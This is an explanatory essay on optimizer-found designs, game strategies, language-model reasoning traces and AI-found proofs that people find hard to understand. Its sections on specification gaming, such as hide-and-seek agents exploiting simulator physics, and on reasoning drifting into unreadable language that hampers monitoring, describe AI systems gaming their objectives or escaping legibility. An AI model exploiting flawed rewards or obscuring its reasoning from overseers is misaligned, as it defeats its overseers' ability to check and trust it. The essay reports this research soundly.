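Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton designs parts for radio chips by dividing a small area into squares and using a program to choose which ones to fill with metal. A grid of 18 by 18 squares allows 2^324 layouts, or about 10^97. Simulating the electromagnetic fields of each candidate is slow, so the group trained a neural network to predict the results and used its predictions to guide an evolutionary search. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (2024) reports that this produces designs in minutes. The layouts look like QR codes. In Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, Sengupta said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

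Two years later his group found a way to make some of them more understandable. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 layouts as grids of text characters. Without a calculator or simulator, the model had to redraw each layout as an equivalent circuit, a diagram of ordinary components that should behave the same way, and predict its response at several frequencies.

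The model correctly identified which pieces of metal were connected in all 22 layouts. It described one evolved layout as a low-pass ladder followed by a coil to ground, and judged that some of the metal had no effect. If that reading is right, part of the layout works on the same general principle as Campbell's filter of 1917. The model's numerical estimates were less accurate. It placed features of the evolved designs about 16% too low in frequency and misjudged the intended frequency of all five layouts designed for 40 GHz. Its errors were smaller on layouts that the researchers had filled in at random, which suggests that it was applying circuit theory and did not need to recognise a designer's plan.

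Zhou and Sengupta then used the explanations to repair seven designs that failed their specifications. The model could change at most 12 squares in each and see the results of five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. These repairs are better evidence of understanding than a plausible description, because a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to lead to a successful repair so quickly. The understanding is still a language model's, but an engineer can check an equivalent circuit and learn from it. These layouts therefore look less alien than they did in 2024.

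### Physics experiments designed by machine

Mario Krenn's quantum optics program, Melvin, combined ordinary laboratory parts at random and simulated the results. One setup seemed to create a form of entanglement, a link between the properties of separate particles, that Krenn thought those parts could not produce, so he suspected a bug. Dharna and colleagues cite this line of work as an example of experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

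The setup depended on the technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about. Certain crystals occasionally turn one photon of laser light into a pair. If the paths from two crystals overlap exactly, no measurement can show which crystal produced a pair, and the two possibilities combine into one quantum state.

Krenn and his colleagues turned this into a general method by drawing each light path as a dot and each crystal as a line joining the two paths its photons take. Suppose four crystals join the paths A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. All four detectors can fire together if photon pairs come from A–B and C–D, or if they come from B–C and D–A. Since nothing records which happened, the result is an entangled state of four photons. The diagrams make the strategy legible because physicists can use them to work out what new setups would do, and can apply known theorems about graphs to show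 that some states cannot be produced. Krenn's later programs searched through the diagrams directly and removed unnecessary lines. In 2024 Xiao-Song Ma's group at Nanjing University built a working experiment based on one of their designs.

Krenn also worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in a journal in 2025) presents 50 designs that outperform the best human plans in simulation. The search started with a dense grid of lasers and mirrors whose settings could all vary smoothly. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so the program could also choose which parts to use by adjusting the settings.

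The raw designs were messy, so the team pruned them by removing parts that did not affect performance, then looked for known physics in what remained. In one case this took months. Adhikari recalled in 2025 that the program had added a ring several kilometres long, in which light circulated before reaching the detector. The team eventually connected the ring to a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. The team does not claim to have explained all 50 designs, and published them partly so that other physicists could study them.

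### When the score or simulator is wrong

Some designs look strange because the score or the simulator differs from what the designer had in mind. Dharna and colleagues divide such specification gaming into two overlapping types. In one, the score rewards something other than the real goal. In the other, the score is reasonable but the environment allows something it should not.

Thompson had to fix a flaw in the score before his experiment succeeded. A circuit that copies its input to its output is useless, and it should score zero because both tones are high half the time. But the measuring equipment gave totals that differed by about 0.7% between the two tones. When the constants k₁ and k₂ were equal, copying the input therefore earned a small score, and the search got stuck on circuits that did this. Thompson fixed the problem by choosing values of k₁ and k₂ that cancelled the difference.

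A well-known example of a flawed environment is a simulated game of hide-and-seek that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2019. The hiders scored when they were all out of sight, and the seekers scored when they could see any of them. Through self-play, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place far away from the shelter. After about 380 million games, the seekers started using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers had not expected this "box surfing". It worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the floor, so an agent holding the box beneath it could move the box by moving itself. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

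Box surfing can be understood without special expertise once you know the one fact about the simulator that makes it possible. Most published exploits can likewise be explained in a sentence or two, as something the designer overlooked and the search found. The true proportion of exploits that are this simple could be lower, since collections of anecdotes favour cases that somebody understood. But there is some reason to expect simple explanations, because an exploit often replaces a hard task with an easier one, and easy tasks usually have short solutions.

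Finding the explanation can still take some investigation. Lehman and colleagues describe a system that evolved rules for routing signals and produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The researchers expected to find a bug in the scoring, but the solution passed every possible test. It depended on the order in which the software checked the rules, which made up for the missing ones. In 2002, Layzell and Jon Bird reported that when they tried to evolve a circuit that oscillated by itself, some of their circuits instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them.

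Odd behaviour can also be a good solution that uses no loophole. Lehman and colleagues describe how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small wheeled robots that had to reach a light. The textbook controller steers towards the light, but many of the evolved robots spun their way there, which looked like a malfunction. Watson and Ficici found that far more settings produced useful spinning than useful steering, so a random search was much more likely to find spinning. Spinning also kept working at higher speeds and got stuck in corners less often.

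How surprising a strategy is therefore tells us little about how easy it is to understand. A strategy can also be hard to understand without surprising anyone. For example, chess players expect a complete endgame table to win, but they still can't follow its longest wins.

### Separable parts and hidden interactions

Thompson describes how human engineers keep circuits manageable by dividing a system into parts they can understand, limiting how the parts affect each other, and treating groups of parts as single units in a larger design. Koza's searches had some of this structure because they used standard components. In a simple circuit diagram, a capacitor affects other components only through its wires, so an engineer can work through a ladder circuit one rung at a time.

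Familiar parts alone do not make a design easy to understand. Koza counts wire antennas among the designs built from engineers' usual elements, but the wires in an antenna influence each other through the space between them, so the shape is hard to divide into parts with separate jobs. Sengupta's layouts are more free-form, yet some of them seem to reduce to a short chain of components. Understanding a design depends mostly on whether people can divide it into parts that interact in only a few known ways.

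Free-form geometry makes that division hard to find, but as long as the physics is known, people can keep looking for it in simulation, where they can easily delete parts and test simpler versions, as Krenn's team did. Physics missing from the simulator is a bigger obstacle. Thompson and Layzell could not reproduce the central effect outside the original type of chip, and connecting instruments to the circuit sometimes stopped it from working.

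Designers can push a search towards more readable solutions. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved small neural networks with and without a penalty for each connection. With the penalty, the networks divided into modules much more often and adapted faster to new tasks. Varying the test conditions can make solutions less likely to depend on the quirks of a single device. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. NASA's team similarly scored versions of each antenna with slightly different bends.

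Such restrictions may rule out some of the best designs. Thompson thought his 32 cells took up much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. A search that had to avoid hidden interactions could not have found that circuit. But requiring NASA's antenna to tolerate errors in the wire ruled out few useful designs, because an antenna that works only when every bend is perfect is no use on a satellite.

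## Games with several players: conventions, bluffing and cooperation

Whether an antenna works depends on the antenna and on physics. Whether a strategy works in a game also depends on the other players, who may be learning at the same time. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If V_i is player i's average result, π_i is that player's strategy and π_−i stands for everyone else's, an equilibrium satisfies

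V_i(π_i, π_−i) ≥ V_i(π_i′, π_−i)

for every player i and every alternative strategy π_i′.

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Such a game can have several equilibria, but they all have the same value, and each player can use a strategy from any of them without changing that value. Suppose strategies A and B form one equilibrium, and C and D form another. A guarantees the first player at least the game's value, and D stops the first player from getting more, so A against D also gives that value. This gives self-play a fixed target. AlphaZero's runs could settle on different replies in the Ruy Lopez because neither reply relies on the opponent expecting it.

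The argument fails when players can gain together, or when two can team up against a third. These games can have many equilibria with different values, and strategies from different equilibria may do badly together.

### Bluffing and very large bets

Two-player poker is zero-sum, and bluffing follows from the arithmetic. In a simplified final round, the pot holds 1 unit, and the bettor has either the best possible hand or a worthless one. The opponent's hand is somewhere in between, and the bettor bets b. If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent can fold every time, and the best hands win only the pot. If the bettor bluffs too often, the opponent can always call. A call wins 1 + b against a bluff and loses b against a strong hand, so if bluffs make up a share q of all bets, the opponent gains nothing by calling when

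q(1 + b) = (1 − q)b, or q = b / (1 + 2b)

The opponent must in turn call a share 1/(1 + b) of bets, or bluffing becomes profitable.

| Size of bet | Bluffs as a share of bets | Share of bets the opponent calls | Average winnings per strong hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% | 1.33 pots |
| The pot | 33% | 50% | 1.50 pots |
| Ten times the pot | 48% | 9% | 1.91 pots |

Larger bets earn more here because they let a player bluff more often for each strong hand. In real poker the opponent may hold the best hand, so very large bets are profitable only in some situations.

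Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, worked out its strategy without using human games and beat leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em in 2017. The professionals lost even though the researchers gave them a record each day of every hand Libratus had held. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown recalls that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. A professional with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes deciding whether to call.

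Top players had ignored such overbets because they associated them with bad players, who made them for no reason. According to Brown, overbetting was one of the main things the professionals learned from the match, and it has since become much more popular in high-stakes games. Libratus had rediscovered bluffing, while its use of overbets was new to the professionals but something they could learn. The table shows the basic reason overbets work, although choosing when to make one takes much more skill.

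### Cheating, tit-for-tat and extortion

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum. In a common version, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Constant cheating is an equilibrium. If the game is likely to continue for long enough, so is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. A player who cheats once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates gets 5 + 0 points over two rounds, compared with 3 + 3 for cooperating in both.

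Dharna and colleagues recount that agents trained independently kept cheating. Each one learned as if the other were a fixed part of its surroundings, and cheating then adds 1 or 2 points to any round. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, a method that takes the other player's learning into account. A LOLA agent adjusts its strategy θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where θ₂ is the other player's strategy and Δθ₂ is the change that the other player's next learning step will make to it. That change depends on θ₁. A strategy that punishes cheating does well on this measure because it pushes the other player towards cooperation. To the researchers' surprise, the LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat.

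A later method, M-FOS, trains agents to influence how an opponent learns without explicitly modelling that learning. It found the extortion strategies mentioned earlier, which William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012. One of their examples cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperate, 1/2 after only the opponent cheats, 7/26 after only the extortioner cheats, and 0 after both cheat. Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner's average score exceeds 1 point by three times as much as the opponent's does. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.9 points a round and the extortioner about 3.7.

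So agents playing the same game arrived at three different known strategies, depending on how they learned. A strategy based only on the previous round consists of just five probabilities, including one for the opening move, so there is little room for one that nobody has described. Even so, theorists had studied the game for decades before they noticed extortionate strategies of this kind.

### Two pairs that cannot mix

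Tit-for-tat pays both players more than constant cheating does, so there is a reason to prefer it. In other games the equilibria tie. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right. They both score the number in the table:

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First driver keeps right | 0 | 1 |

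One pair of drivers trains together until both keep left, and another pair trains until both keep right. Each pair gets the maximum score of 1, and no driver can gain by switching sides alone. If the pairs swap partners, both new pairs score 0. Keeping left is a convention, a way of playing that works only because the other players expect it.

If each training run is equally likely to settle on either side, drivers from different runs score 0.5 on average. With ten equally good choices, they would score 0.1. The chance that two runs agree is the average score here, whereas in the earlier model of solution families it only described the task.

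An arbitrary convention is unfamiliar in a different way from a 549-move chess win. Anyone can learn the convention from one sentence, but studying the game wouldn't reveal which one a particular run had adopted.

### Hanabi with partners and with strangers

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test of cooperation, both between agents that train together and between strangers. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to play cards of five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out every card of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. The game ends after three misplayed cards.

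In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents by self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with one another instead. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

Their remedy, other-play, uses a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and scores unchanged. Swapping red and blue is a symmetry of Hanabi. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the average score of two partners. Other-play maximises the average of

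J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the relabellings φ. A code that gives red a special meaning fails under most relabellings, so it earns little in training.

The effect also appears in a simpler game, where two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Agents trained by other-play choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that both players can single out.

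In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65 without other-play, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07, so other-play accounts for only part of the improvement. Twenty people from a board-game club averaged 15.75 with the best agent trained with both methods and 9.15 with a self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored about 21 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so playing well with similar agents did not mean it could play well with people.

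Other-play removes only conventions that break a symmetry. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works after any swap of colours. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) dealt with such codes in *Off-Belief Learning*, which trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a partner had chosen them at random, while expecting sensible play from then on. A hint then conveys only its literal content, for example that a card is green, without the conventional meaning that the card is safe to play. Agents still learn to give useful hints.

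A guessing game illustrates this. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal too, or quit for 1 point. Bob can guess the animal, winning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or quit for 0.5. Self-play agents use the light as a code and score 10 with about half of the other agents and −10 with the rest. Under off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, so he would quit and earn 0.5. Alice therefore removes the barrier, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any partner.

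In turn-based games, off-belief learning has a unique solution in theory. Researchers can also repeat it, using each level's play to interpret past moves at the next level. Conventions then return in a predictable order. Hu and colleagues compared average Hanabi scores with three kinds of partner:

| Training method | Training partner | Separately trained agents | Imitator of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
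| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 scores suggest that players can score almost 21 points without conventions. The imitator was a weak partner, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stronger human-like agents for their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, using more than 100,000 two-player games. With these partners, off-belief learning scored 21.04, other-play 13.91 and plain self-play 10.16. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.43, or 9.91 when given a description of the human conventions. Off-belief learning used no human games, yet beat methods that learned from a small sample of them.

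### What people add to literal hints

Removing arbitrary codes therefore brings agents closer to human play. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how close. For every card played, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Their "convention gap" is this predicted failure rate minus the actual one. If 30% of plays are predicted to fail but only 5% do, the gap is 25 percentage points.

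The gap was 1.6 points for level 1 of off-belief learning, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people on a Hanabi website. The level 5 agents scored higher on average than the people, so the gap doesn't measure skill. On conventions that people and agents shared, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. Much of the remaining difference came from hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for level 5. The website's players publish and teach their conventions, so casual players may rely on them less. There is no particular reason to expect an optimizer that starts from the rules to find the same conventions.

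Other recent methods make separate training runs agree without human examples. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three actions. Two players score 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses each. If either chooses the third, they score 1. Ordinary training settles on one of the two risky conventions. A strong bonus for acting randomly keeps the first two actions equally likely, so the third scores highest on average and becomes the most likely action in every run. After training, the researchers make the agents always take their most likely action.

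Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same strategy. In Hanabi, a standard algorithm with a larger bonus gave nearly perfect scores between separately trained agents. In another game, Yokai, the runs agreed only when the bonus was so large that they all played very badly. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that self-play across many environments also produced agents that could cooperate with new partners, including people. This may work because a code that suits one environment is of little use in the next.

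### Diplomacy with and without human games

Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. Players reveal their orders simultaneously and often need other players' units to support their attacks. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

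Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, DORA won 87% of 26 games against top players. Opponents trained to exploit it won more than 85% of their games, so it had not fully reached equilibrium.

In the seven-player game, equally good players average 14.3% of the points. One DORA agent scored about 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORA agents. DORA agents from separate runs were also incompatible, and one scored 3% to 8% against six copies of another. A support order must match the attack exactly, so allies have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports. Either choice can be stable, as with the two drivers. Six copies of one agent coordinate easily against an outsider, so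 these results do not show that DORA's conventions were better than human ones.

A year later, many of the same researchers added a human prior, a pull towards human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human games. They then trained agents to maximise

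expected value − λ × Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

where π(a) is the agent's probability of choosing action a, τ(a) is the imitator's, and Σ adds up over all actions. The sum measures the divergence from human play and is zero when the probabilities are identical. The number λ sets how much the divergence costs. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best probabilities are proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

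where Q(a) is the expected value of the action. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the agent chooses B about 11% of the time. With λ = 0.1 it does so 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always.

The resulting agent, Diplodocus, planned for opponents with a range of λ values, including some opponents strongly tied to human play. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. It could therefore predict human-like opponents while remaining almost free to depart from human play itself. Agents that started from the imitator but trained without the penalty drifted away from human play.

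The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. The two versions averaged 27% and 26% of the points and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Three experts judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed about which version, and one expert called the version they had not chosen "very weak".

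### Fleets for Germany and an abandoned England

Diplodocus still played in ways that surprised experts. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, Meta's agent for the version of Diplomacy in which players talk, recalled several examples for Dharna and colleagues. People usually play Germany with armies, but Diplodocus built mostly fleets and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets could not protect Germany's western border, so the plan depended on France not attacking. Most French players left Germany alone because they thought its fleets were no threat. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

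Zijlstra adopted part of this approach. When under attack, he now heads for areas that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia, instead of prioritising his home centres. But he won't copy the full German opening, because it commits everything to an alliance with France before he knows whether France is friendly. Experienced players learn to wait and see who wants to cooperate, which gives more consistent results. He suspects that the opening would improve his average, but he would hate to throw away a game he could have done well in.

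He describes the opening as novel but learnable. He can explain why it works, but he chooses not to play it because he cares about consistency as well as his average score. The agent was trained to raise only its expected score. The opening also depends on what French players believe, so it might stop working if they learned to attack.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Diplodocus gets its human prior from recorded games, while language models get theirs mainly from text. That prior helps when people already share a way of communicating. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that language models matched people at a hint-and-guess game and used the same strategies.

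The models did much worse at the cat-and-dog game, where people have no agreed code for the light. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each described its choice as the usual or natural one. When models wrote programs for the game, many chose a code by alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog". In German the order is reversed, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

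More capable models were not reliably better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, took the safe option of removing the barrier, while much larger ones often gambled on the light. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time, but only about 5% when told that its partner was an identical copy, even though the copies did not share a consistent code. More reasoning made some newer models safer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

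Hayler and colleagues then gave both partners the same written principle, which was to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace. The models now consistently removed the barrier. But in games where partners had time to develop a code together, the principle made the models too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

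## Language models rewarded for being right: their reasoning and their proofs

Each model in Hayler and colleagues' games had a partner who needed to understand it, but a model solving a problem alone does not. Before it answers, it usually writes a reasoning trace, which may run to thousands of words of calculations, guesses and corrections. Developers often reward only the final answer, so that training doesn't require the trace to be readable to anyone else. Mathematical proofs found by machines raise a similar problem, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if no person can follow it.

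### Rewarding only the answer

Developers train these models in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of one, in an enormous amount of human text. This gives it a strong human prior, so it will most likely continue a half-finished calculation the way a person would.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem several times, and the program gives a correct final answer 1 point and a wrong one 0. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely, depending on how far its score is above or below the average for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. A common version of the method reinforces or discourages every token in an attempt equally, so an odd phrase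 in a correct attempt becomes more likely along with the step that solved the problem.

The quantity that training increases is the chance of a correct answer,

Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

where x is the problem, y is the correct answer, z is a possible reasoning trace, π is the model's probability, and Σ adds up over all possible traces. Only the total matters. Any trace that leads the model to the right answer is as good as any other, so the near-optimal set is huge and most of it may be unreadable. The reasoning stays readable only as long as the habits from the first stage survive. Developers can protect those habits with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play, but some training methods leave it out.

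### Habits that came from human text

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which went from the first stage to the second without training on worked examples of reasoning in between. As training continued, it wrote longer traces and re-examined its own steps more often. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

R1-Zero checks its work and turns back from dead ends, as people do. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that models pick up such habits in the first stage of training, rather than rediscovering them through reinforcement learning. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen reached an accuracy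 of about 60% and Llama about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen checked its results and backtracked much more often than Llama.

The researchers then gave Llama example traces with these habits before reinforcement learning, and it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well. Reinforcement learning had strengthened the habits, but the models needed to have them first. People's writing is full of such checking, so this isn't rediscovery in the sense used here. The experiment covered only one game and two small models.

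Yang Yue and colleagues made a broader claim the same year. They argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose strategies it already had, and doesn't add new ones. Their test gives a model many attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

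Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. For example, suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time before training, and 90% and 0% of the time afterwards. With one attempt at each, its average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, but the trained model solves only the first.

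A model can sometimes guess a short numerical answer in 256 attempts, so success on this test doesn't always mean it had a sound strategy. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia also found exceptions when they trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Both groups may be right, because reinforcement learning can select from existing strategies when a useful one is already fairly likely, and has to build a new one when none is.

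### When reasoning stops looking like ordinary language

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek later rewarded a version of the model for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning easier to read but its answers slightly less accurate. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) notes that bilingual people also switch languages, so mixing them isn't clearly a departure from human language.

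Sullivan and Koller describe stranger cases. After reinforcement learning on school arithmetic problems, a small model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. A reasoning trace from OpenAI's GPT-5 included the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". A milder example is the style that users call "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models, in which "only owners can land" means that only owners can merge a change into a program. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 study in which Jose removed the unreadable parts of some traces and the models then did much worse, so at least some of the apparent nonsense was useful to them. Unreadable reasoning makes it harder to monitor what a model is doing.

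Sullivan and Koller proved that rewarding only correct answers puts no limit on how far a model can drift from human language, whereas training it to imitate a fixed set of examples does. They measure drift by

Σ P(z, y | x) × log(P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x))

averaged over problems, where P is the probability that a person would write a particular trace and answer. The measure is large when the model hardly ever writes what people often write.

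Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. Their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning, so the theorem doesn't prove that the best reasoning must become unreadable. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time. A model that answers correctly 99% of the time has a drift of about 1.18 from its answers alone, and one that does so 99.99% of the time has a drift of about 3.01. The drift grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, even if every trace is in plain English. A clear argument that few people would have thought of also counts as drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how much drift a useful level of accuracy requires.

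Their experiments are more informative about actual training. When the original model couldn't do the task, models drifted more under reinforcement learning than under imitation. When the researchers trained the same model on the same problems more than once, each run drifted differently, much as separate Hanabi agents settled on different codes. This suggests that at least part of the unfamiliar language is an arbitrary convention and that the problems could be solved in many other words.

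In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito tested how readable reasoning traces are to weaker models. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They showed two weaker models progressively longer openings of a trace, starting with the first few per cent, and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem. A trace scores well if it helps throughout and doesn't just reveal the answer at the end.

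More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for helpfulness and was among the four most accurate. The researchers used only problems that all the large models had solved, which excluded the hardest ones, where Sullivan and Koller would expect the most drift. The test also measured what helps a small model, which may differ from what helps a person.

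Other results also suggest that the loss of readability is often small and not inevitable. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training for correctness alone lowered readability scores from a language-model judge by 2.1 points, while a more readable method scored about 94. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, again without a stage of worked examples. The model began dividing its reasoning into numbered steps without being asked to. On 90 competition problems, its traces beat those of four other strong models in comparisons of coherence and clarity. A model that large may already have been able to solve many of these problems, in which case it had little need to develop a new way of writing.

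### Machine-found proofs of 2026

In mathematics, the reward for a correct answer can be unusually exact. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step is explicit. Lean's kernel, a small central program, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. Lean can confirm that a result is correct without explaining it, and it accepts a proof with meaningless names and no comments as readily as a clear one.

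In 2026, AI systems found proofs that differ greatly in how well people understand them, including some about the speed of algorithms. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and many computer scientists had assumed the work must grow roughly as n² for a list of n numbers. An internal Anthropic model found a method whose work grows roughly as n^1.9992. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof before publishing it. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did similar work on an AI-found method for minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. OpenAI also published a way to multiply very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method, and outside researchers have since re-proved the result.

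| Result | Announced in 2026 | First published as | What people have done with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force | 8 September | 166-page paper and Lean code | Experts had learned little from it two weeks later |
| Faster 3SUM algorithm | 5 October | Paper by two researchers | They simplified and strengthened the model's proof |
| Faster matrix multiplication | October | Proof from OpenAI | Outside researchers re-proved it |
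| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | October | Proof from OpenAI | Experts had worked through it by 19 October |
| Euler equations, no outside force | 20 November | Readable paper and Lean code | People can follow the written proof |
| Navier–Stokes equations, no outside force | 20 November | Rough paper and Lean code | Experts broadly understand the strategy |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | About 17 million lines of Lean code | Experts know the outline but not the whole argument |
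| Minimum spanning trees in linear time | 23 November | Paper by three researchers | They checked, simplified and clarified the AI's ideas |

The mathematician Terence Tao ranked the three results of 20 November by how "digested" they were, putting the Euler proof first and the Riemann proof last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on all three with heavy use of AI, so the use of AI alone does not explain the differences among them.

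### A Navier–Stokes proof "not written for humans"

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work on the question. They found a flow that blows up, and OpenAI published a Lean proof and a written paper.

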